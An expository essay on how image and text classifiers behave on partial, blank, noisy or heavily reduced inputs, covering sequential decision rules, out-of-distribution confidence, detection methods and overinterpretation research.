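Category-epitomes and Mohian and Csallner's counts both require the right label. A program doesn't have that label during a game, so it needs a rule that uses only the strokes so far. One simple rule is a fixed confidence threshold. *AI Drawing Partner* (2025) describes a program that draws with a user and responds to a recognized object once its confidence passes 30 percent.

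The statistician Abraham Wald developed a rule in the 1940s that derives the threshold from the error rates a user will accept. It is called the sequential probability ratio test, and in its basic form it chooses between two labels, such as "ladder" and "bicycle":

1. When a stroke arrives, divide the probability of that stroke in a ladder by its probability in a bicycle. The result is the likelihood ratio.
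2. Take the natural logarithm of the ratio and add it to a running total.
3. Answer "ladder" if the total reaches an upper bound, answer "bicycle" if it reaches a lower bound, and otherwise wait for another stroke.

Let α be the acceptable chance of calling a bicycle a ladder, and β the acceptable chance of calling a ladder a bicycle. Wald's bounds are approximately:

upper = ln((1 − β) / α), lower = ln(β / (1 − α))

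If both error rates are 5 percent, the upper bound is ln(0.95 / 0.05), or about 2.94, and the lower bound is −2.94.

Suppose that 60 percent of ladders and 50 percent of bicycles begin with a plain straight line. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, and its logarithm is 0.18. The first line therefore takes the total only 6 percent of the way to the bound. Suppose each later stroke is about 2.2 times as likely in a ladder as in a bicycle, which adds about 0.8:

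| Strokes so far | Running total | Probability of "ladder", with equal priors | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 54% | wait |
| 2 | 0.98 | 73% | wait |
| 3 | 1.78 | 86% | wait |
| 4 | 2.58 | 93% | wait |
| 5 | 3.38 | 97% | answer "ladder" |

Real strokes would add different amounts. A large circle would lower the total, and the program would then need more strokes to reach either bound.

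Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other rule with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test, provided that the observations are independent and come from the same distribution. With equal priors, a total log-likelihood ratio of 2.94 corresponds to a probability of 95 percent. A two-label classifier could therefore apply the test by waiting until its confidence reaches 0.95, but only if it is calibrated at every stage of a drawing. A network trained only on finished drawings probably isn't calibrated on unfinished ones.

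### Many labels and dependent strokes

With two equally common labels, "ladder" starts at even odds, but with the 345 labels of Quick, Draw! it starts at 1 to 344, which has a natural logarithm of −5.84. A probability of 95 percent corresponds to log-odds of 2.94, so the strokes must add 5.84 + 2.94, or 8.78. If they favoured "ladder" over all the other labels combined at the same rate as in the example, the program would need 12 strokes instead of five.

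In practice, most labels can be ruled out quickly. Two long rails and a rung nearly rule out "octopus" but leave "fence" as a possibility, so the wait depends mainly on the most similar labels. The usual version of the test for many labels updates the probability of every label by Bayes' rule and stops when the highest one passes a threshold. This is close to optimal when the permitted error rate is very small, but it lacks the exact guarantee of the two-label test. A program can also shorten the wait by offering several labels, as Mohian and Csallner's program does by showing its top three.

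Strokes are not independent either. Someone who has drawn two rungs of a ladder will probably draw a third, but someone drawing a fence may well add another crossbar, so the third line adds little evidence beyond the first two. Computing each likelihood ratio given all the earlier strokes corrects for this. The logarithms still add up correctly, but the strokes no longer meet the conditions for the proof that the test needs the fewest observations.

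A program that ignores the dependence between strokes will count the same evidence more than once. Suppose strokes three to five in the example are repeated rungs, worth only 0.2 each once the first two strokes are known. The correct total after five strokes is then 1.58, which gives "ladder" a probability of 83 percent, but the program would calculate 97 percent and answer.

A drawing also has a limited number of strokes, whereas Wald's test assumes that more observations are always available. An avatar icon has 3.8 strokes on average, so a program that needs five will often run out and have to guess or abstain. Research on early classification, which means labelling a sequence before it is complete, therefore weighs accuracy against delay. The right balance depends on how harmful a wrong label is compared with waiting.

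### Multimodal models with the option to ask

In *ProactiveBench*, De Min, Roy and colleagues (2026) gave 22 multimodal models, which accept text and images, a similar choice between answering and waiting. One of their seven tasks starts with the first stroke of a Quick, Draw! drawing. The model can choose one of four labels, say that it doesn't know, or ask for more detail, which brings a more complete version of the drawing. A wrong label or an "I don't know" ends the round as a failure, so a model that can't identify the drawing should ask.

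Most models rarely requested more strokes. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open-weight model, identified 80 percent of the finished drawings. When it started from the first stroke, it made about one request for every ten drawings and identified only 3 percent. GPT-5.2, the newest model in the test, made requests about as rarely and identified 14 percent, though later models may do better.

The scores understate how well the models would guess early in an ordinary game, because De Min and colleagues removed every drawing that at least six of the 22 models could identify from the first stroke. Without this filter, GPT-4.1 was right 35 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing among four labels.

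A few older and smaller models made requests more often, though not always useful ones. De Min and colleagues replaced the sensible requests with irrelevant ones, such as rewinding the video when the image was a drawing. One version of LLaVA-NeXT then chose a request 49 percent of the time across the seven tasks, up from 37 percent. It seems to have chosen requests more as an alternative to "I don't know" than as a way to get information.

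OpenAI's o4-mini did much better when the prompt hinted that more detail could help. It recognised 62 percent of the drawings, nearly matching its 64 percent on finished ones. Other models requested detail too often. Across all models and tasks, the hint led to requests up to the limit without a correct answer in 16 percent of cases.

Gupta, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2025), in *O3SLM*, wrote that large vision-language models struggle to understand hand-drawn sketches because they lack training data that combines sketches, photographs and instructions. GPT-4.1's score of 88 percent on finished drawings is more encouraging, but choosing among four labels is much easier than naming an object freely. Sparse drawings remain hard for the models in De Min and colleagues' test, partly because the models don't request the strokes they need.

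Training can change this. De Min and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a numerical reward for each answer. The model received 1 for the right label, a fixed amount for a valid request, and 0 for anything else. If the reward for a request is 0.5, answering yields a higher reward on average only when the chance of being right is above one half. The reward for a request therefore sets the threshold at which the model should stop asking and answer.

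With a reward of 0.5 for each request, the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B raised its accuracy on the drawings from 8 to 43 percent and made 1.2 requests per drawing. With a reward of 0.75, it reached 46 percent and made 2 requests per drawing. When the reward for a request matched the reward for a correct answer, the model could never gain more by answering than by asking. It then averaged about 15 requests per image across the seven tasks and rarely gave a correct label.

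## Blank and random-noise images given to an image classifier

A blank image, such as a drawing before the first stroke, fits every label equally well, so by Bayes' rule the classifier should output the prior probability of each label. The same is true of a random-noise image. It contains plenty of detail, but a computer picks each pixel value by chance, so none of the detail depends on the label.

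Two results seem to conflict over how confident a trained classifier will be on blank or random-noise images. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number drives a ReLU network's confidence towards 1. But Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as inputs become less like the training data, predictions tend to move towards the label prior (how common each label is in the training data), which means very low confidence when there are many equally common labels.

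### Why scaling an image raises confidence

The theorem covers networks built from ReLUs (rectified linear units), which replace every negative sum with zero, and from a few similar operations. The argument has four steps:

1. For any one image, each ReLU either passes on its sum or replaces it with zero. Given that on-off pattern, everything else is multiplication and addition, so each logit is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant.
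2. The number of on-off patterns is finite. Each pattern holds within one region of the space of possible images.
3. Multiply every pixel by a growing factor α. Beyond some value of α, the image stays in one region for good. The logit of label k is then α(vₖ · x) + aₖ, where x is the original image, vₖ is the list of weights for that label in that region, and aₖ is a constant.
4. The label with the largest vₖ · x pulls ahead of the others at a steady rate, so its softmax probability approaches 1.

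The theorem requires that no two labels have identical weights in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. It applies to "almost any" input. Exceptions include an image for which two labels tie exactly and an image whose pixels are all zero, because multiplying them by any factor leaves them at zero.

Dividing all the logits by a fixed number is a common way to reduce overconfidence, but the network still becomes overconfident further from the training data because the gaps between the logits keep growing. Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function network, which measures how close an input is to stored training examples, approaches an even split between the labels as the input moves away from those examples.

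The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have fixed limits, such as 0 for black and 1 for white. Hein and colleagues therefore multiplied noise images by larger and larger factors until the classifier's confidence reached 99.9 percent, then set every value above 1 back to 1 and measured the confidence again.

| Training data | Median factor needed | Share of images still above 95% confidence after clipping |
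|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 labels) | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 labels) | 9.9 | 99.8% |

Multiplying by 8.1 pushes every value above 0.12 past the limit, so about 88 percent of the values in a typical CIFAR-10 test image end up at 1, compared with about 96 percent for the house numbers. The resulting images were nearly white with scattered specks, yet the networks labelled almost all of them with more than 95 percent confidence. So high confidence is possible within the allowed range of pixel values, which the proof doesn't cover.

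### Why predictions drift towards the label prior

If a network has to ignore its input, its best output under the usual logarithmic penalty is the label prior. Kang and colleagues call the best constant output for a given penalty the optimal constant solution.

They tested the drift on eight datasets. The test images included corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, clip art of office furniture, blurred faces, and sketches and artistic renditions of objects from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One dataset consisted of product reviews, so the finding isn't limited to images.

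Kang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar a test set was by training a separate, simple classifier to tell it from the training data. A score of 0.5 meant the classifier could not tell the two apart, and 1 meant it separated them perfectly. They then measured the distance between the network's predictions and the label prior with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and increases as they become more different. The more unfamiliar the test set, the closer the predictions were to the prior.

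The evidence for the product reviews is weaker. To make the shift larger, Kang and colleagues kept only the reviews that the network had misclassified. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone would probably bring the predictions closer to the prior.

Their explanation is that unfamiliar inputs produce features that the next layer's weights barely respond to. Suppose a layer multiplies one feature by 3 and ignores another. Features of (2, 0) produce 6, while features of (0, 2) produce 0, although both pairs are equally large. Kang and colleagues made three measurements that fit this account, in networks trained on digits and small photographs:

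- As the test images became noisier or more rotated, a smaller share of their features lay in the directions to which the next layer's weights respond strongly.
- The products of weights and features shrank relative to those for familiar images. The effect grew from layer to layer and was clearest near the end of the network.
- When the researchers replaced the features at a late layer with zeros, only the bias terms were left to determine the output, and the output was close to the best constant answer.

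A larger network trained on ImageNet showed the same trends on sketches and renditions.

Kang and colleagues also proved a version of this for simplified networks with two labels. Training pushes each layer of a very deep and wide network towards responding to a single combination of features, so most unfamiliar inputs produce almost no output. In these networks, the final bias term depends only on the training examples closest to the boundary between the labels. It matches the label prior only if those examples have the same mix of labels as the full training set.

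They name two exceptions. The first is digits altered specifically to mislead the network, which made the features grow and moved the predictions away from the prior. The second is a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. Blurring the faces moved its estimates towards the average, as expected, but impulse noise (scattered extreme pixels) raised them. The researchers suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles, though they aren't sure.

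So random noise carries no information about age but can still activate a feature that the network uses to estimate it. This effect can be large. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 95 percent on ordinary test photographs and 83 percent on noise, although the label prior would give 10 percent. Noise lowered confidence toward the prior, as Kang and colleagues describe, but only by 12 percentage points of a possible 85.

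### One network with both behaviours

Consider a network with labels A, B and C, whose final bias terms are 0.2, 0 and −0.2. The image adds a signal of strength s to the logits, in the proportions 2, 0 and −1:

logits = (0.2, 0, −0.2) + s × (2, 0, −1)

| Signal strength s | Logits | Softmax outputs for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2, 0, −0.2 | 40%, 33%, 27% |
| 0.1 | 0.4, 0, −0.3 | 46%, 31%, 23% |
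| 1 | 2.2, 0, −1.2 | 87%, 10%, 3% |
| 5 | 10.2, 0, −5.2 | above 99.99%, the rest almost zero |

If classes A, B and C make up 40, 33 and 27 percent of the training data, the network returns those percentages, the label prior, when the signal is zero. Suppose ordinary photographs have a signal of 1 and a noise image has a signal of 0.1, because most of its features do not match the learned weights. The network's confidence on the noise is then 46 percent, not far above the prior. If the signal grows in proportion to the pixel values, multiplying the noise image by 50 raises the signal to 5 and the confidence above 99.99 percent.

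Both findings can therefore be true of the same network. Kang and colleagues mostly changed the image's content, while Hein and colleagues kept the image and increased its scale. Confidence depends on how strongly the image activates features that favour one label over the others. Distance from the training data does not determine it, since the scaled noise is much farther away than the original noise yet produces much higher confidence.

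*Exactness at Inference* (2026) also concludes that both results are correct in their own settings. It adds that convergence to a constant can be the more dangerous failure, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling value than one far outside the expected range. That is a good point about networks that predict quantities, such as ages, but a classifier that falls back on an even label prior shows low confidence, which is a useful warning.

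Low confidence no longer serves as a warning when one label dominates the training data. Suppose 95 percent of the photographs used to train a factory inspection system are labelled "no defect". If the camera fails and the network reverts to the label frequencies in its training data, it will label every blank image "no defect" with 95 percent confidence.

### What normalisation does to a blank image

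A black image has pixel values of zero, but the network rarely receives those zeros because most systems first subtract the average pixel value of the training data and divide by the standard deviation. If the average is 0.45 and the standard deviation is 0.22, black becomes about −2.0 and white becomes 2.5. The network then receives all zeros only when the image is a uniform grey of 0.45.

The effect on the signal depends on the network's first layer. An edge detector outputs zero on any uniform area because its positive and negative weights cancel. A detector for brightness or colour may respond strongly to black or white. Many convolutional networks also add a border of zeros, which creates a sharp edge around a black image whose pixels are now at −2.0.

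Some systems instead normalize each image using its own average and standard deviation. For a uniform image, this means dividing zero by zero. Programs usually avoid that by adding a small constant to the divisor, so every pixel becomes zero. But a photograph taken with the lens cap on usually contains slight sensor noise. Dividing by the standard deviation of this noise stretches it to the contrast of an ordinary photograph, so the network receives an image of noise.

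An input of zeros doesn't make the later features zero, because the first layer adds its bias terms and the next layer multiplies the results by its weights. Kang and colleagues removed the features near the end of the network, where few layers remained. Their measurement is good evidence about the last bias terms but doesn't establish that a blank image produces the label prior.

Normalisation can also happen inside the network. Layer normalisation, standard in transformers, rescales each input's features to a fixed overall size. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2024) that this limits the logits, so scaling the input cannot push confidence all the way to 1. Batch normalisation, which uses averages stored during training, does not limit the logits for unusual inputs.

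A limit on the logits may be too high to prevent high confidence. If layer normalisation capped the signal in the invented network at 5, the network's confidence could still exceed 99.99 percent. Kang and colleagues found similar drift towards the prior with and without layer normalisation, even though it can enlarge weak features. This is probably because features of a fixed size can still align poorly with the next layer's weights.

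### The absence of familiar features

In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) proposed a related explanation for why a low top logit is a good sign that an object is new to a classifier. They hypothesized that the logit is low mainly because familiar features are absent, not because the network has detected something new. For example, a network trained on bicycles and ladders has features for wheels and rungs. Its training did not require a feature for antlers, so a photograph of a deer mostly leaves its features inactive.

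A network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes had, on average, about ten strongly active features for images from those classes and about six for images from the other four classes.

In a second experiment, Dietterich and Guyer blurred the main object in each photograph but left the background sharp. Features that became weaker must have responded to the object, at least in part. In 857 photographs of unfamiliar objects, these features accounted for nearly all the variation in the top logit. In the photograph with the lowest top logit, missing object features reduced the logit by 6.2, compared with 1.3 for all other features together.

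A blank image is an extreme case of missing features, but some features become more active when a pattern is absent. A network can compute such a feature by subtracting the response to the pattern from a large positive bias term. Blurring strengthened some features of this kind. A blank image could fully activate one that counts in favour of a label.

The hypothesis also implies that someone could disguise a new object as familiar by adding traces of familiar features. Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023), in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, confirmed this with one small network trained on 20 labels. When they used the top logit as a measure of familiarity, it separated new objects from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.83. After they repeatedly adjusted the pixels of the new objects to raise that logit, the AUROC fell to 0.01, meaning that the new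 objects almost always scored as more familiar than the familiar ones.

### Fooling images

In 2015 Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune published images that contained no object people could recognise but that neural networks labelled with high confidence. These became known as fooling images. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) reported that rejecting predictions with a low softmax probability helped somewhat with unfamiliar inputs but did not solve the problem of fooling images.

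Fooling images are found by searching for high confidence, so they are poor evidence of how a network responds to typical noise images. Hein and colleagues measured the difference with a digit classifier, whose confidence on noise images averaged 46 percent. They then altered each image, changing each pixel by up to 0.3, to make the classifier as confident as possible. The average rose to 100 percent, although the altered images still didn't resemble digits.

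### Blank images and current ImageNet networks

*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) tested ImageNet classifiers on 17 kinds of simple synthetic image, including solid black, white and grey. For each detector meant to reject images unlike the training data, it set the threshold to accept 95 percent of ordinary ImageNet photographs, then counted how many synthetic images the detector also accepted. The detectors included plain softmax confidence; the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features are from the average features of the nearest label, allowing for how much features normally vary; and ViM, which combines features with logits.

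| Network | Detector | Black images accepted | White images accepted | Grey images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, pretrained | Softmax confidence | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Mahalanobis distance | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | ViM | 0% | 100% | 46% |
| ConvNeXt, with or without pretraining | Softmax confidence | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Mahalanobis distance | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | ViM | 100% | 100% | 100% |

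Checking the classifier's confidence was enough to reject every blank image, while more elaborate detectors that do well on real photographs often accepted all of them. The confidence check was less reliable on another of the 17 kinds of synthetic image, where it accepted 60.5 percent of the images when used with the ConvNeXt that had no pretraining (earlier training on a larger collection of photographs).

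These results fit the drift towards the label prior but don't show how close the outputs get to it. For two networks that Bitterwolf and colleagues use as examples, the threshold was a confidence of 38 percent. With 1,000 equally common labels, the prior for each is 0.1 percent, so a network's confidence could fall below the threshold on every blank image and still be far from the prior.

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, explain why distance-based detectors fail on blank images. They found that plain and noisy images produce unusually small features in most of the ImageNet networks they examined. The Mahalanobis distance these detectors compute tends to be low for small features, so the detectors treat the images as familiar. When the researchers halved the features of unfamiliar photographs in one network, or set them to zero, its detector accepted every photograph.

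Rescaling every feature vector to the same length before measuring the distance largely solved the problem. The detector had failed 5, 10 and 14 of the 17 synthetic tests on three networks, and with rescaling it failed none.

Recent networks therefore often produce small features for blank and noisy images, as Kang and colleagues' mechanism predicts, but they do so less reliably for unfamiliar objects. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) found that out-of-distribution images tend to have smaller features than familiar ones, even after ordinary training. But Müller and Hein found that natural photographs of unfamiliar objects often have larger features than ImageNet photographs, and they attribute earlier findings of small features mostly to simple networks and very long training.

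A similar drift towards a constant can occur outside image recognition. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) studies transformers that predict one column of a table from example rows supplied with the question. It proves that if a new row is so unusual that the network gives all the example rows about equal weight, the network makes the same prediction for every such row. The proof assumes the equal weighting, and the mechanism differs from shrinking features, so it supports the finding about images only indirectly.

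### Training for low confidence on noise

Hein and colleagues proposed adding noise images to the training data. In their method, CEDA (confidence enhancing data augmentation), half of each training batch is noise images, and training penalizes high confidence on these images. They made the noise by shuffling the pixels of training images or choosing pixel values at random, then blurred it and restored the contrast.

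A related method, ACET (adversarial confidence enhancing training), searches near each noise image for the version classified with the highest confidence and applies the penalty to that version. The table gives average confidence on new noise images and on noise images altered by a longer search of the same kind.

| Training data | Noise: ordinary training | Noise: CEDA | Noise: ACET | Altered noise: ordinary training | Altered noise: CEDA | Altered noise: ACET |
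|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46% | 10% | 10% | 100% | 10% | 16% |
| SVHN | 72% | 10% | 10% | 100% | 95% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83% | 10% | 10% | 100% | 98.5% | 11% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61% | 1% | 1% | 100% | 98.5% | 1% |

Confidence split evenly among the labels would be 10 percent each with ten labels and 1 percent each with 100, so both methods worked almost perfectly on unaltered noise. On three of the four datasets, only ACET also worked on altered noise. Neither method raised the error rate on ordinary test images by more than 0.8 percentage points.

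The new noise was generated the same way as the training noise, which makes the test fairly easy. Unfamiliar pictures were harder. On images of clothing, the digit classifier's average confidence fell from 65 percent to 37 percent with CEDA and 24 percent with ACET. On CIFAR-100 photographs, the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence stayed at about 76 percent with either method. Training on noise probably teaches a network little about real objects, which is one reason to train on unrelated photographs instead, as a method called outlier exposure does.

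ACET doesn't remove the scaling problem either. For the CIFAR-10 network, it raised the median scaling factor needed for 99.9 percent confidence from 8.1 to 45.3. After the images were clipped to the normal pixel range, only 3.4 percent still had a confidence above 95 percent, but the share for house numbers was 50.2 percent.

### An extra label for unfamiliar inputs

Another remedy is to add a "none" label and train it on unrelated images. In the usual version, the label's logit grows linearly with the scale of the input, as the other logits do, so one of them may grow faster. Rashid and colleagues instead compute the "none" logit as a weighted sum of the squared features, with all weights positive, plus a bias term. Squares grow faster than the features themselves, so in a ReLU network the "none" logit eventually becomes the largest as almost any input is scaled up.

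One test of this used noise scaled up 10,000 times and networks trained on five image collections. With the threshold set to accept 95 percent of familiar images, ordinary networks accepted over 99 percent of the noise, while networks with the squared formula accepted none. Networks with a plain "none" label accepted between 0 and 80 percent, depending on the training collection.

The advantage mostly disappeared on images with normal pixel values. Across six test sets of unfamiliar pictures and noise, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network accepted 51.1 percent of images on average, compared with 5.7 percent for the network with a plain "none" label and 6.0 percent for the squared version. Most of the reduction seems to have come from training on 300,000 images from outside the task.

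The squared formula also gives little protection against a blank image. Suppose the invented network with labels A, B and C has an extra label whose logit is s² − 1, where s is the signal. At a signal of 5, this logit is 24 and the extra label gets almost all the probability. For a blank image, which has a signal of zero, the logit is −1 and the extra label gets only 11 percent. Raising the bias term from −1 to 1 would increase that to 47 percent, but would also lower the confidence in A from 80 to 51 percent on an ordinary image with a signal of 1.

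Kang and colleagues use the drift by training a network to predict the points for each choice, then selecting the choice with the highest prediction. In their experiment, a correct label earns 1 point, a wrong label loses 4 and abstaining earns 0. With ten equally common labels, always giving the same one earns an average of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4, or −3.5 points. When the input contains little information, the predictions drift towards −3.5 for every label and 0 for abstaining, so the system abstains.

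In tests on four image datasets, this system abstained more often as the images became less familiar, and it earned more points on them than an ordinary classifier that had no abstain label. Kang and colleagues don't expect it to beat the best specialised methods. It also depends on the signal becoming weak, so if a noise image strongly activates the features for one label, the predicted score for that label can stay above zero and the system will answer.

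## Photographs cut down to a few pixels

A photograph that has lost most of its pixels is harder to judge than a blank image, because the remaining pixels came from the object or its surroundings and may still be evidence for the label. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) kept only one pixel in 20 of small photographs. Networks labelled the results about as accurately as the full pictures, while people could hardly label them at all. The researchers called this failure overinterpretation, which means that a classifier labels an image confidently from parts that people find meaningless.

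### How the search removes pixels

A sufficient input subset is a minimal set of pixels that keeps the network's confidence in its label above a chosen threshold when a neutral grey, the average of the training data, replaces all the others. Carter and colleagues used this procedure on CIFAR-10 photographs, which are 32 pixels wide and 32 high:

1. Mask each remaining pixel in turn, by itself, and record the network's confidence in the label it gave the full photograph.
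2. Permanently mask the pixel whose loss lowers that confidence least.
3. Repeat both steps until no pixels are left.
4. Put pixels back, starting with the last one removed, until the confidence reaches the threshold.

For a 1,024-pixel image, this requires running the network about 525,000 times. A larger ImageNet photograph would need about 4 billion runs, so for those images the researchers estimated every pixel's effect at once and masked 100 pixels at a time.

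With a threshold of 99 percent, the average subset for three CIFAR-10 networks was between 2.2 and 2.5 percent of the photograph, or 22 to 26 pixels. On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed 9 percent of the pixels to reach a confidence of 90 percent, and many of them lay outside the object. For a pizza, the pixels followed the edge of the plate and the table behind it, and for a giant panda, they included bamboo.

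The researchers also cut every CIFAR-10 photograph to 5 percent of its pixels, keeping the 51 or so that the search would remove last. On average, the networks' confidence was slightly higher on these pixels than on the full photographs. This is possible because the search can discard pixels that lower confidence in the label, along with those that don't matter.

Four people labelled 100 of the reduced photographs, choosing from the ten CIFAR-10 labels. They were right 19 percent of the time with 5 percent of the pixels, 40 percent with 30 percent, and 68 percent with half. People get about 94 percent of full photographs right, and guessing would give 10 percent. Colour probably accounts for the small advantage over guessing with 5 percent of the pixels, since blue dots suggest an aeroplane or a ship.

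One of the networks, ResNet18, labelled 94.8 percent of the remnants correctly, compared with 95.2 percent of full photographs. The method almost guarantees similar accuracy because it keeps the pixels that preserve the network's own label, but it is surprising that so few pixels were enough.

General overconfidence explains some of this, but not all. When the researchers divided the logits by a fixed number to improve calibration, ResNet18's average subset grew only from 2.5 to 3.5 percent. VGG16's grew from 2.2 to 8.3 percent, and the number of test photographs that reached 99 percent confidence fell from 9,048 to 23.

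### Questions cut to a word or two

*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) had already reported something similar in text. Its method, input reduction, repeatedly removes the word that matters least to the model's confidence, for as long as the answer stays the same. In one example, a model used a paragraph about Nikola Tesla to answer a question about how he had spent an investor's money. It gave the same correct answer when the question was reduced to the word "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

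Questions about paragraphs and questions about images both shrank to an average of 2.3 words. People's scores fell from 81 to 32 on the paragraph questions and from 76 to 41 on the image ones. When people compared a reduced question with one that had lost the same number of words at random, they preferred the reduced one only slightly more than half the time.

These inputs still contained a lot of information, though, because Feng and colleagues cut only the question and left the paragraph or image whole. A paragraph often makes some questions much more likely than others, so a system may guess the answer without the question. The system's confidence is harder to justify in another of their examples, where a paragraph gave the practice grounds of two American football teams and the question asked where the Broncos practised. The method first removed the word "Broncos", which left two possible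 answers, but the system's confidence stayed at about 0.9.

As a remedy, the researchers trained the models further to give high-entropy outputs on reduced questions. Accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed. After this training, questions about paragraphs could be reduced only to 5.0 words on average, but questions about images could still be reduced to 2.9.

Newer language models do badly when a fixed rule chooses which words to delete. In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) reduced questions to their nouns, verbs and numbers, then cut them further, and tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to single digits. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the rule ignored which words each model's answer depended on. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) tailored the cuts to each model. It removed an average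 of 86 percent of the characters from prompts for Llama-3.3-70B without changing the substance of the answers, but it cut only the worked examples, not the questions. This result is better evidence of redundancy in the prompts than of overinterpretation.

### The smallest crops that people recognise

People can also recognise an object from a very small piece of a photograph, if it is the right piece. Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, looked for the smallest such pieces. They cropped photographs or lowered their resolution step by step until more than half of participants failed to identify the object. The last version that people still recognise is a minimal recognisable image.

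After one more slight cut, far fewer people recognised the image. The researchers measured this drop with the recognition gap, the share of people who recognise the smallest recognisable crop minus the share who recognise the next one down. If 90 percent recognise the first and 20 percent the second, the gap is 0.7. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* reports an average gap of 0.71 for people and 0.14 for computer vision algorithms on the same crops. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features and processes that the algorithms lacked.

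The comparison is somewhat unfair to the algorithms. The researchers stopped cropping at the point where people began to fail, which partly guarantees a steep drop in human accuracy. An algorithm's accuracy may drop just as steeply at some other crop.

Still, a crop keeps neighbouring pixels together, so it preserves parts of the object and their arrangement, while the scattered pixels of a sufficient input subset break up every outline. People seem to depend heavily on arrangement, and current multimodal models are worse at using it. *GestaltBench* (2026) tested people and three such models on 60 images that require combining local cues to recognise a larger figure. People were right 67 percent of the time on average, and none of the models exceeded 30 percent.

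### Whether masking itself produces the confidence

An image reduced to 51 coloured pixels on a grey background resembles no photograph in CIFAR-10, so it is out of distribution (OOD) for a network trained on full photographs. The remaining pixels keep their original colours, but masking their neighbours may give each one sharp edges on every side that were not in the photograph. The network may therefore be confident because of the masking, in which case its confidence is poor evidence of how it labels ordinary photographs. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) raises the same objection for text, where researchers often replace a word with a special placeholder.

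Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, showed that the objection is serious. They blacked out small squares in ImageNet photographs, and the ResNet-50 network's answers drifted towards "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The first two are reasonable labels for a pattern of black squares. The network soon changed its answers even when the researchers removed the least relevant squares first. Whatever fills the gaps influences the prediction, although it is meant to represent missing information. The researchers named this effect missingness bias.

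A vision transformer can avoid the filling because it divides an image into squares and processes them as a list, so researchers can leave some squares out. The transformer that Jain and colleagues tested this way kept its original label much longer than ResNet-50, and when its label changed, the new one was usually related to the old one. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) uses the same technique for this reason. The technique removes whole squares, so it can't isolate single pixels.

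Masking alone can't explain why the search for sufficient subsets preserves the original label, because missingness bias usually changes it. When Carter and colleagues kept a random 5 percent of the pixels, networks trained on full photographs classified only 10 percent of the images correctly, the same as guessing.

But there are more than 10⁸⁶ ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024. A search through that many may find patterns that work only against a grey background and only for one network, much as a search can produce fooling images. Consistent with this, one ResNet18 labelled the remnants with 94.8 percent accuracy, while a second, trained on the same photographs from a different random start, labelled the same remnants with only 25.8 percent accuracy. Carter and colleagues infer that CIFAR-10 contains many different patterns, any of which a network might learn to rely on, but quirks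 of a single network would explain the result just as well.

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) suggests that missingness bias may be fairly shallow. In one example, blacking out irrelevant parts of a brain scan changed a classifier's answer from "tumor" to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. The researchers left the classifier unchanged and added a small linear correction to its logits, trained to restore the label of the unmasked input. Across medical images, text and tables, this often worked at least as well as retraining the whole model. The classifiers had evidently still extracted useful information from what was visible. The gaps were chosen at random, so the correction may not work on dots chosen by a search.

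### Training new networks on the remnants

Carter and colleagues addressed the objection about masking by training new networks only on training photographs reduced in the same way. Grey images with a few dots therefore resembled what these networks were trained on. The table gives the results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full photographs | Full photographs | 95.2% |
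| Full photographs | 5% of pixels, chosen by the search | 94.8% |
| Full photographs | 5% of pixels, chosen at random | 10.1% |
| 5% chosen by the search | 5% chosen by the search | 95.0% |
| 5% chosen at random | 5% chosen at random | 51.3% |
| 5% chosen by the search | Full photographs | 20.9% |

The new networks did as well on the dots as the original networks did on full photographs. The researchers conclude that the dots are real statistical patterns in the dataset, and that the original networks' confidence was not just a calibration error.

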